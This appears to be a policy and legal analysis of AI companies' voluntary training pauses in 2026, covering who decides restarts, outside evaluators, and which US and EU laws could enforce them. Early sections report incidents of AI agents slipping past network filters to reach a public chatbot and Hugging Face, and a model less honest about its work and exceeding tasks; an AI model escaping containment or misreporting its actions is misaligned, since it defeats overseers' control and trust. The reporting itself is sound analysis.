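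Anthropic's incidents resembled OpenAI's. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic said its model Mythos 5 had shown "motivated reasoning" by holding on to its initial belief that it was in a simulation. Both companies asked METR to review the incidents. Fortune also quotes a popular commentator who posts as Roon and wanted the next slowdown to come "proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events".

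### OpenAI's pause in September

The next pause was also a reaction to an incident. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training was supposed to search an offline copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools.

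This time OpenAI announced the pause while it was still in force. The company said the pause would last until it had "validated that the gap is resolved" and carried out more red-teaming (deliberate attacks on its own defences), according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. OpenAI also said it would not resume training the model involved.

OpenAI resumed on 1 October, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The company said frontier training would have no access to the live internet until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". It did not describe those safeguards, so only OpenAI can say when it has met that condition.

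In the September pause, too, OpenAI set the condition, tested its own systems and concluded that it could restart. UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* reports that on 23 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI had promised only to close one gap and test further, so these findings do not prove that it restarted too early. But an outside judge might have wanted to see them before allowing the restart.

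OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September during the pause, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It would like this documentation to amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that the aviation and nuclear industries use. If OpenAI bound itself to that rule, a missing document would mean an automatic pause. For now, it calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says it is working on a framework.

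Around the same time, OpenAI cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that in tests the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to go beyond a task without asking. OpenAI said Astra was not among the models whose training it had paused. Altman treated the cancellation as an ordinary product decision, and he may have been right, since misleading users also makes a model a bad product.

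By 18 November OpenAI was describing all this as a general practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company paces its work, "including pausing internal training" or holding back models, when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The document describes what OpenAI does without promising that it will continue. The decisions remain internal. The Safety Advisory Group may review them, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

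### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day rule

Anthropic says its next pause did not follow an incident. In its share prospectus of 26 October, it told investors that it was delaying the pretraining of its next model. Amodei announced the delay to the public on 30 November and called it a proactive step. The company wanted to move technical staff to safety and security, and to set up computing systems that would protect its weights better, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company also said it had fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems.

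On the same day, Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to research the capabilities of later ones. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with less and less human involvement. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as Anthropic's. UNN attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

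La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes the waiting period as experimental. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls Anthropic's measures "first steps" that the company hopes "to formalize over time", which implies that they are not yet formal. He said that Anthropic might lengthen the wait, but nothing in the announcement stops the company from shortening it.

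The essay also contains a much broader statement that attracted less attention. Amodei considers a general halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, because he thinks AI can be built safely, but he adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Taken literally, this goes further than the 2023 pause commitment, since it has no exception for competitors. It also depends only on what the company believes, and nobody outside Anthropic could show that it had changed its mind about safety and carried on.

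Scripps News reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models. Outsiders can check this more easily than the other two measures, because customers would notice a new model at once. What counts as new is less clear, since the company had released updates to its top models, Mythos and Fable, in recent months.

Anthropic acted quickly on one recent pledge. In a September essay that also called for an industry-wide slowdown, Amodei committed the company to admitting outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic reached an agreement with METR in October, and the evaluators had started work by the end of November. On the company's wider record, thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't.

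### Who decides and who can check

| Pause | What stopped | When it ends | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, reported 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Already over | None at the time |
| OpenAI, reported 18 August | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | When OpenAI has more evidence of alignment | None at the time |
| Anthropic, disclosed 1 September | Training in some environments | After new monitoring and stronger sandboxes | METR review of the incidents |
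| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Gap closed and more testing done; ended 1 October | METR and Redwood tested the systems, with findings published after the restart |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Pretraining of the next model | January, or later if Anthropic is not satisfied | METR, working inside the company |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Use of a new model for capability research | 14 days after training | METR, working inside the company |

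In every row, the company that paused also decides when to restart. Reviewers can embarrass it, but neither company has given them a veto. A company that wanted an outside veto could let an outside evaluator certify that its condition was met. OpenAI's September condition would have suited this well, because a competent tester can confirm that a gap in a network filter has been closed.

The 14-day rule would be the hardest to check without access to the company. An evaluator would need records of who used the new model and for what, and would have to separate capability research from safety research, a distinction Anthropic itself draws. The two overlap because a better method of finding errors in a model's code can serve either purpose.

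The wording of these announcements also affects whether anyone could hold the companies to them under national law. The August statements mostly describe the past, so they can only be challenged as inaccurate. OpenAI's September condition and Anthropic's January date concern the future, so the companies could fail to honor them.

### Scoring the companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded all 16 companies that had accepted the 2023 commitments. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on public evidence that it had kept them. The average score was little more than half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent.

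The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Those 11 companies are very unlikely to do nothing to protect some of their most valuable files. They had probably published little about it, either because they saw no benefit or because they did not want to help attackers. A zero in this study therefore means that there is no public evidence of protection, which is a fair complaint against a company that made a public promise, but it does not mean that the company broke the promise.

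High scores have the opposite problem, because a scorer can give a company credit for listing security measures without being able to check any of them. In an account of its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) listed strict access controls, tests by hired attackers and rewards for outsiders who report flaws. Seventeen months later, OpenAI's agents got out of its research systems and into Hugging Face, and the company acknowledged that it had not been monitoring every training run in which models used tools. The incident does not show that the 2025 account was false, since keeping thieves out is a different task from keeping a model in, but it does show how little a good disclosure score can reveal about security in practice.

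The Seoul promise to publish a framework is easier to check. Of the 20 companies that signed, 12 had published one by 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the documents. Nine of them, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, G42 and Magic, set capability thresholds. Without a threshold, it is hard to see what would trigger the Seoul promise not to develop a model.

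Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed how much the twelve frameworks commit each company to do. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries, covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and who is responsible for them. They note that new laws increasingly rely on these documents to hold companies to account, so the quality of the text matters.

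This method catches vague promises that a simple count would miss, but it assesses only the version of a document that was read. After its last revision in 2025, Anthropic's policy included a commitment to pause, but nine months later the commitment was gone. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the pledge Anthropic signed in Seoul not to develop a model at all if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds. Anthropic now allows itself to argue that its own models add little to the risk its competitors already create. A study that checked only whether companies had published frameworks would count Anthropic as compliant before and after the change.

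None of these methods would work well for a declared pause, because outsiders can rarely confirm its dates or what has stopped. A scorer would also have to know whether the company restarted because it had met its condition or because it was tired of waiting, and companies rarely publish the reason. METR's evaluators may be able to see it at Anthropic in January, when the company has to decide whether its condition has been met.

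## Which national laws can hold a company to a declared pause

If Anthropic starts pretraining before January, or turns out never to have delayed it, anyone who wants to hold the company to its announcement will need a national law that applies. Most of the candidates are American laws, which rarely require a company to do what it announced and mainly punish statements that were false when made. A company that falsely claims to have paused therefore faces much more legal risk than one that pauses and then changes its mind.

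Amodei's announcement of 30 November mixes facts with plans. His statement "We've delayed pretraining" was either true or false on the day he wrote it, as was his claim, reported in Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, that no safety incident caused the delay. His statement that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January describes a plan, and it was false only if the company did not intend to follow it.

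A company could also delay training but lie about the reason. If Anthropic had been waiting for chips, customers and investors who admired its caution would have been deceived even though the delay took place. In its prospectus, Anthropic said it delayed training to protect model weights and intellectual property from theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. In his post five weeks later, Amodei also mentioned alignment. A plaintiff's lawyer would compare the two explanations closely, but the difference is not evidence of a lie, since a company can find a second use for a delay.

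### Promises and reliance

A contract needs an offer, an acceptance and something given in exchange. Amodei's readers did not accept an offer or give anything in return, so there is no contract to enforce.

American courts sometimes enforce a promise without a contract, under a rule called promissory estoppel. The plaintiff must show that the company made a clear promise and should have expected people to act on it, that the plaintiff reasonably did act on it, and that only enforcing the promise would avoid injustice. Judges can limit the remedy, often to the money the plaintiff lost by relying on the promise.

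General Motors won the best-known case of this kind on a company's public assurances. While seeking tax relief from Ypsilanti Township in Michigan, it had said that new investment would let its Willow Run plant keep producing cars and employing people if demand was favourable. When the company decided to move the work to Texas, a judge ordered it to keep the work at Willow Run. A Michigan appeals court reversed that order in 1993, reasoning that companies naturally talk about jobs when they seek tax relief and that such talk is not a promise. The township had given General Motors tax relief and dealt with it directly. A rival that postponed its own training run after reading Amodei's essay would have a weaker case, because Anthropic promised it nothing.

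Employees are better placed to show reliance. Amodei says in the essay, as quoted by thezvi, that many recruits joined "because we were known for some responsible or positive practice". An engineer who turned down a better-paid job because of Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause could use that sentence as evidence. But the company had reserved the right to amend its policy, so the engineer could not reasonably have expected the commitment to last forever. An engineer paid partly in Anthropic shares would also find it hard to show a loss.

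A plaintiff who can prove that a company never intended to keep its promise may sue for promissory fraud. Besides the broken promise, the plaintiff needs evidence of what the company intended when it made the promise, such as a training schedule that never changed.

Paying customers can much more easily hold a company to a promise about what they bought. CNET's *Anthropic Sued Over Alleged False Advertising on Claude Max Subscription Usage Limits* (2026) reports a class action by customers who say Anthropic misled them about a $200-a-month plan. They can point to a price and the usage they expected for it, but nobody has paid Anthropic for a delay.

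### Consumer deception

The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces it, must show that a claim is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and to affect their choices about a product. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. Consumers and rivals cannot sue under this law.

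The first case against a company usually ends in an order about its future conduct, and the large penalties come if the company breaks that order. In 2011 the FTC accused Google of deceiving consumers about their privacy, and Google settled. A year later Google paid $22.5 million over its tracking of users of Apple's Safari browser, which the FTC said broke the settlement (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026).

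The FTC's privacy cases show that a company can deceive people by failing to do what it said it would. But Google's users relied on its assurances when they handed over their data. Someone who subscribes to Claude in December gets the same product whether or not Anthropic has begun training the next one, so the FTC would struggle to show that the delay affected the purchase. Amodei wrote that responsible practices that attract recruits to a company sometimes attract customers too, which would help the FTC's case a little.

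State laws let more people sue. California's consumer statutes apply to a company's statements about its own conduct as well as those about its products. In 2002 the state's supreme court let an activist, Marc Kasky, proceed with a suit against Nike over press releases and letters defending working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The court treated these statements as commercial speech because Nike was describing its own business to potential customers. Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million. Under that reasoning, Amodei's sentences about Anthropic's training could be commercial speech, even though most of his essay argues for legislation and so has much stronger First Amendment protection.

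Kasky did not have to show that he had lost anything. Since California voters changed the law in 2004, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the statement. A customer who bought a subscription because of the delay could seek a refund and an order barring the company from repeating the claim. The state's attorney general and some local prosecutors do not need to show a loss, and can seek up to $2,500 for each violation.

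### What a rival can do

The most promising law for a competitor is the Lanham Act, a US federal statute on trademarks and false advertising. It covers false statements of fact in advertising about a company's goods, services or "commercial activities", a phrase broad enough to include a training schedule. The competitor must show that the statement was likely to deceive customers and influence what they bought. If it wins, it can get a court order stopping the claim and compensation for its losses, which a judge may increase up to threefold. It can sometimes also recover the advertiser's profits.

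The Supreme Court settled who may bring such a case in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014). Lexmark, which makes printers, had told firms that refurbish its toner cartridges that it was illegal to use Static Control's chips for the job. Static Control sued, although the two companies did not compete directly. The Court let the case go ahead and set out two requirements:

- The plaintiff must be protecting a commercial interest in its sales or reputation. A deceived consumer therefore cannot sue, even if the consumer lost money.
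- The deception must have caused the injury fairly directly, usually by leading customers to take their business away from the plaintiff.

OpenAI or Google would therefore have to find customers who chose Claude because they believed that Anthropic had delayed training. Some banks or hospitals may care enough about safety to have done so, but proving it customer by customer would be difficult. The rival would also have to show that the statement was advertising, which courts generally take to mean commercial speech that is meant to influence buyers and reaches enough of them. An essay about legislation fits this definition poorly, but a slide about the delay in a sales presentation shown to hundreds of companies would fit much better.

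If the delay was real and Anthropic ended it early, the November statement was still true when customers read it, so the rival has no case. It would have one if Anthropic restarted training but left a page on its website saying training was on hold. Even then, a rival might hesitate to sue, because Anthropic's lawyers could demand the rival's internal records, and OpenAI has made similar claims about its own pauses.

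### What investors can do

Investors who sue over a misleading statement about a listed company usually rely on the federal rule against securities fraud. They have to prove that the statement was false in a way that mattered to investors, that the company knew this or was reckless about it, and that they traded shares and lost money as a result. They do not have to show that they read the statement, because courts presume that the market price reflected it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can bring its own case without showing any loss.

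Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise may not mean that investors cared about the delay. The index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy, as Tech Trenches points out. The prospectus had also already disclosed the delay.

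Proving a loss would be even harder. Suppose it comes out in February that Anthropic never delayed anything. Investors who bought in November can recover damages only if the news pushes the share price down. It might, because customers and regulators would trust the company less. But Anthropic had warned investors that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, so some investors might welcome the news that the next model was ahead of schedule. An early end to a real delay would raise the same problem.

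Buyers in an initial public offering (IPO) have a simpler claim if the prospectus contained an important false statement. They have to prove only that the statement was false when the offering documents took effect and that they can trace their shares to the offering, not that the company knew it was false or that they relied on it. If no delay had been planned, Anthropic would face a serious risk of liability under this rule. However, damages cannot exceed the fall from the $83 offer price. The shares closed at $106.45 on 30 November, so a buyer who still held them then had lost nothing. The rule also does not cover Amodei's essay, which wasn't part of the prospectus.

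Since 1995 a separate rule has protected companies' forecasts and statements of plans. The rule applies if the company labelled the statement as forward-looking and attached meaningful warnings, or if the plaintiff can't prove that the company actually knew the statement was false. Congress excluded statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so the rule doesn't cover forecasts or plans in the prospectus. Judges may still excuse a forecast there if it came with specific warnings.

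Amodei's essay appeared eleven days after trading began. A plaintiff could argue that it was still connected with the offering, but a court would more likely treat it as an ordinary statement by a listed company. The rule protecting forecasts would then make it very hard to sue over his remark about extending the delay. It would not protect the statement that Anthropic had already delayed training, because that is not a forecast.

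If Anthropic restarted in December without telling anyone, investors would have to argue that it should have updated its November statement. American courts disagree about whether a company must update a statement that was true when made. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2024 that silence alone is not fraud, so the investors would need another statement that the silence had made misleading.

Anthropic may announce in January that it is satisfied with its progress. That would be an opinion, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that an honest opinion in a prospectus is not false just because it turns out to be wrong. Such an opinion can still mislead if the speaker leaves out facts that undermine it. For example, if METR's evaluators had told Anthropic in December that its security was not ready, announcing satisfaction without mentioning this would be risky.

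Some of Anthropic's critics make a broader complaint. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, publicly accused the company of using its reputation for safety to win the confidence of investors, employees and the public while retreating from earlier commitments. This complaint would probably fail as a securities claim. In February, nine months before the offering, Anthropic openly gave up its general promise to pause, so people who bought shares in November can hardly say they relied on it.

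### Musk v. OpenAI and the duties of charities

Charity law can hold an organisation to its purpose for decades, which is why Elon Musk used it against OpenAI. Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit and gave it $38 million in its early years. He sued in 2024, arguing that OpenAI and its leaders had broken their promise to keep it a charity by building a profitable business inside it.

Ordinarily only a state attorney general can enforce a charity's purposes, so Musk had the right to challenge OpenAI's restructuring only if his gifts had created a charitable trust (Fortune, 2025). A charitable trust is property that the recipient must use for a stated purpose. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to stop the restructuring while the case continued, because whether a trust existed was "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

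By January 2026 the judge had found enough evidence for a trial on four of Musk's claims against OpenAI: breach of charitable trust, two kinds of fraud, and unjust enrichment, according to the order on FindLaw. Musk said he had attached two terms to his money, that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. The judge also held that he could sue even though he had given the money through an intermediary, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

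Musk lost on 18 May 2026 because he had waited too long to sue. Gold and Delouya (2026) report in *Musk loses case against OpenAI* that an advisory jury found he had known of the conduct he complained about as early as 2021, and that the judge adopted its verdict at once. The time limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. Musk said he would appeal.

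The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise. The earlier rulings are more useful because they show that a donor who attached clear terms to a gift can at least get to trial. A donor who gave money to a nonprofit laboratory on the written condition that it would not train models above a certain size, and who sued promptly, would have a better case than Musk's, but a member of the public who only heard the laboratory announce a pause would have no case.

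The attorneys general of California and Delaware got more from OpenAI by negotiating than Musk did by suing. In October 2025 they agreed not to oppose its restructuring if it met several conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps control of the business. On safety and security, directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the foundation's board can require safeguards, including stopping the release of a model.

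These commitments are much firmer than a blog post because they were made to public officials who can enforce them. Judge Gonzalez Rogers was clearly reluctant to undo those officials' work, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. But the conditions let the committee stop releases without requiring it to, and they do not mention pauses in training. If OpenAI had restarted a day after announcing its September pause, that alone would not have broken them.

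### Directors of a public benefit corporation

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, not a charity. Its charter names a public benefit, which its directors must balance against the interests of shareholders and of people affected by the company. Outsiders cannot enforce this duty, even those the benefit is meant for. Shareholders can if together they own at least 2 per cent of the company or, where its shares are listed, at least $2 million worth. At the price on 30 November, $2 million was about 18,800 shares, which many funds could easily own.

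Shareholders who sued would still be very unlikely to win. Directors satisfy their duty if they are informed, have no personal interest in the decision and reach a result that some sensible person could approve. Damages are seldom available. Anthropic also states in its prospectus that it "cannot assure" investors that it will achieve its stated purpose. Shareholders could not replace the directors either, because the founders jointly control a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, but thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust.

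The duty to consider outsiders is more useful to a company that wants to pause. Holland & Knight, a law firm that advises companies on slowing AI development, lists directors' duties among the legal risks. A shareholder of an ordinary company might complain that its directors gave up revenue to benefit outsiders. Anthropic's directors can answer that Delaware law requires them to consider those people.

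### California's law on safety frameworks

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to follow their own safety documents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of incident. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

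SB 53 does not require a framework to include a pause, but if a company includes one, skipping it is a violation. The company can remove the pause without approval or advance notice. It only has to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a "material modification". DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define that term, so a company could argue that a small change needs no explanation. An amendment would not excuse an earlier breach.

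A company can also dispute what its framework means. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the wording, which it had written itself, was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods. A court would have to decide what the wording meant before it could fine the company.

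Anthropic keeps two documents, as critics have reported. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it announced that a new Frontier Compliance Framework would serve as its framework for that law and other regulations, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy". The 2026 version of the voluntary policy also says that Anthropic will deal with differing legal requirements "through separate documents". thezvi complains that the company makes one submission for the law and another "for real".

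Anthropic can therefore change its better-known voluntary policy without changing the one it has designated for SB 53. The notice had praised the law for preventing companies from quietly abandoning such commitments later. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect. Because it explained the change the same day, it did all that SB 53 would have required even if the voluntary policy had been the one designated under the law.

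California's attorney general could try to treat Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and its SB 53 framework as one document. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and the voluntary policy fits that description. Anthropic also cited the policy as an example of the practices the law would formalise when it endorsed the bill in 2025. But SB 53 requires each developer to publish "a" framework, and Anthropic has clearly stated which document is its framework, so the company probably has the better argument.

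The part of SB 53 that best fits the November announcement is its ban on a frontier developer making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. This ban does not depend on either document. Amodei presented the delay as a safety measure on a personal blog, but he was describing company decisions as chief executive, so a court would probably attribute the statement to Anthropic. If the delay was invented, the attorney general would not have to find a deceived customer or a shareholder who lost money. The law excuses good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, which would protect a company that honestly planned a delay and later changed its plan.

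SB 53 may not last in its present form. Tech Trenches reported that in October 2026 Anthropic was promoting a draft federal bill that critics said would override parts of SB 53. The company then said it would revise that part of the draft, and Amodei argued in his November essay that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, just as Anthropic has to decide whether to start pretraining. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and follow it, but they may amend it if they publish their reasons. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amendments removed a rule in the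 original bill that would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That rule might have forced a company to hold back a model whatever its own framework said.

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties that a company cannot remove by editing its own document. Since August 2025, developers that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU have had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to public health or safety, for example. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover in the previous year, or €15 million if that is higher. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, so a fine this year could reach about $138 million. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion, so next year the limit will be at least $1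 billion.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories agree to continue developing or releasing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable under criteria in their own framework, which can amount to a duty to pause. They may change the framework, but they must send the new version to the Commission's AI Office within five business days. A company that weakened its criteria to avoid a pause would still have to comply with the Act, and the Commission could disagree that the risks were acceptable.

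The Act does not make an announcement binding merely because it is public. But if a company under investigation offers to take certain measures against a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding by a formal decision. Anthropic could turn a delay into a legal duty this way, but only if the Commission had first opened formal discussions with it about such a risk.

### If an early restart causes harm

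Ending a real pause early could cost a company the most if something then went wrong. Suppose Anthropic restarted in December with its security work unfinished, and hackers stole the new model's weights and used them to attack a hospital. The hospital could sue for negligence, arguing that Anthropic had failed to take reasonable care. It could use the November announcement as evidence that Anthropic knew its security was not good enough to proceed, without having to show that the announcement was a promise.

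It would still have to prove that the early restart led to the theft, and that a company owes a duty of care to someone injured by criminals, a duty courts do not always accept. Anthropic takes the general risk of such lawsuits seriously, and warns in its prospectus that insurers may not be able to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Amodei opposes weakening this kind of liability, and wrote that complying with AI laws should not protect companies from it.

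### Anthropic's announcement under each law

| Law | Who may sue | If Anthropic never delayed training | If it really delayed and restarts early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and promissory estoppel | Someone who received a promise and relied on it | Very weak: it promised readers nothing | Very weak, for the same reason |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | FTC | Possible, if the claim influenced customers | Weak, unless it never meant to wait |
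| California consumer law | Customers who lost money; state and local prosecutors | Possible | Weak, as above |
| Lanham Act | Rivals that lost sales or reputation | Possible, if the statement was advertising | None, unless it keeps advertising the delay |
| Securities fraud | Investors who traded at a loss; SEC | Good for the SEC; investors may have no loss | Weak: the statement was true when made |
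| Prospectus liability | Buyers who can trace shares to the IPO | Good if the prospectus was false too, but no damages above $83 | None |
| Charity law | Attorneys general; some donors | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Public benefit duty | Shareholders with 2 per cent or $2 million | Very weak | Very weak |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | Strongest case, but up to $1 million per violation | Only if its compliance framework required the delay |
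| RAISE Act | New York's attorney general | Not in force on 30 November | From January, only if its framework required the delay |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Weak: the Act is about risks, not announcements | Possible, if it left a systemic risk unaddressed |
| Negligence | People harmed | Only after harm | Only after harm, with the announcement as evidence |

Anthropic's 14-day rule carries somewhat more legal risk than the delay because it is a continuing practice. If Anthropic stops following the rule but keeps saying that it does, its statement becomes false. The company can avoid this by announcing that it has dropped the rule. None of the American laws in the table would then make it reinstate the wait, unless its compliance framework required one.

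A plaintiff would need to prove what happened inside the company, and a lawsuit can be a good way to find out. Gold and Delouya report that the evidence in Musk's case included hundreds of pages of private emails, text messages and meeting notes, as well as the diaries of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Similar records would probably show whether Anthropic had ever scheduled a training run for November. Investors suing for fraud usually can't demand such records until a judge decides their complaint is strong enough to proceed, so they would need some evidence before suing.

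An employee could supply evidence that a company's statement about its pause was false. California's SB 53 prohibits false statements about managing catastrophic risk, and it forbids companies to punish employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a suspected violation to the attorney general. An engineer who merely knew the training schedule might not be in that group, but the state's general whistleblower law would probably protect her.

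## Pauses announced during lawsuits and slowdowns agreed with rivals

If a company announces a pause while it is being sued over the dangers of its models, the judge has to decide whether a court order is still needed. American courts are wary of defendants who stop voluntarily. If several companies slow down together, the slowdown itself may violate antitrust law.

### When a defendant says it has stopped

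US federal courts can decide only live disputes, so they must dismiss a case as *moot* if a ruling would no longer have any practical effect. But under the *voluntary cessation* rule, a defendant does not make a case moot just by stopping the conduct it was sued over. Otherwise it could stop when sued, get the case dismissed and start again.

In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), environmental groups sued the operator of a South Carolina waste incinerator that repeatedly put more mercury into a river than its permit allowed. The company came into compliance after the suit began and later closed the plant. The Supreme Court held that these steps would end the case only if it was "absolutely clear" that the violations could not reasonably be expected to recur. The groups pointed out that the company had kept its permit, and the Court left the lower courts to decide whether violations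 might recur.

Nike met this test in *Already v. Nike* (2013). It had accused a smaller company, Already, of copying one of its shoes, and Already had countersued to get Nike's trademark declared invalid. Nike then promised, unconditionally and irrevocably, never to sue Already or its customers over any existing design or close imitation of one. The Court checked how much the promise covered before agreeing that it ended the case. Already could not describe any shoe it planned to make that the promise would not cover.

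In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a government declaration was not enough to end a lawsuit. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, had sued over his placement on the No Fly List. The government took him off the list in 2016, and an official declared that it would not put him back on the basis of the information it then had. The Court let the case continue because the declaration did not rule out relisting him if he did the same things again.

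The French statements of 1974 would probably have failed the American test too. The International Court of Justice ended those cases by declaring France's promise binding. It declined to contemplate that France might break its word, though it let the applicants return if the basis of the judgment was affected. An American court first asks whether the conduct is likely to recur, and makes the defendant prove that it isn't. A binding promise is good evidence that it won't, which is why Nike's promise met the test. But Nike's lawyers wrote that promise to end the lawsuit, and Already could enforce it, while the judges in The Hague had to piece France's promise together from press conferences and diplomatic notes.

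A defendant that stops the challenged conduct may avoid an injunction even if the court doesn't dismiss the case as moot. In *United States v. W. T. Grant* (1953), a man who sat on the boards of competing companies resigned after the government sued. The Supreme Court held that the case was not moot, but it let the trial judge refuse an injunction because the government had not shown a real danger that he would serve on competing boards again.

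### Florida's motion against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that it had hidden ChatGPT's dangers from the public. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that on 28 September he asked a state court in Highlands County to temporarily bar the company from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. He also asked for limits on minors' use of ChatGPT and on what OpenAI says about its safety.

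Uthmeier based part of the motion on calls by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for the industry to slow down. According to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*, Uthmeier called the motion a rare request for an injunction that "the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed", and invited Altman to join it. That overstates what Altman had endorsed, because OpenAI wanted rules for the whole industry, a position its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, repeated in his reply to Florida.

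Pusateri also said OpenAI had already paused training its most capable models and would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards in place". OpenAI announced that pause three days before the motion and resumed training three days after it. Under the federal test, the statement would not have come close to ending the case. OpenAI's promise depended on its own confidence, whereas the government's promise in Fikre's case was at least tied to a fixed body of information. Florida had also asked for approval by somebody outside the company, which the pause did not provide.

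Florida's courts apply their own rules on mootness, though they too can still hear a case if the problem is likely to recur. The pause matters more to whether the judge should grant a temporary injunction, which normally requires showing that serious harm is likely before trial. While training was on hold, OpenAI could argue that there was no urgency. Since 1 October it has had to rely on its new safeguards, such as training without live internet access. Florida can cite the quick restart as a reason not to leave the decision to OpenAI.

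Florida's bigger problem is that its lawsuit is mostly about what ChatGPT does to people in Florida and what OpenAI told them. A judge could accept all of that and still doubt that it justifies supervising every model the company develops. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to court records cited in Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December. A separate group of eight states sued OpenAI in October, seeking financial penalties and an order against developing self-improving models unless the company can ensure they are aligned with human values.

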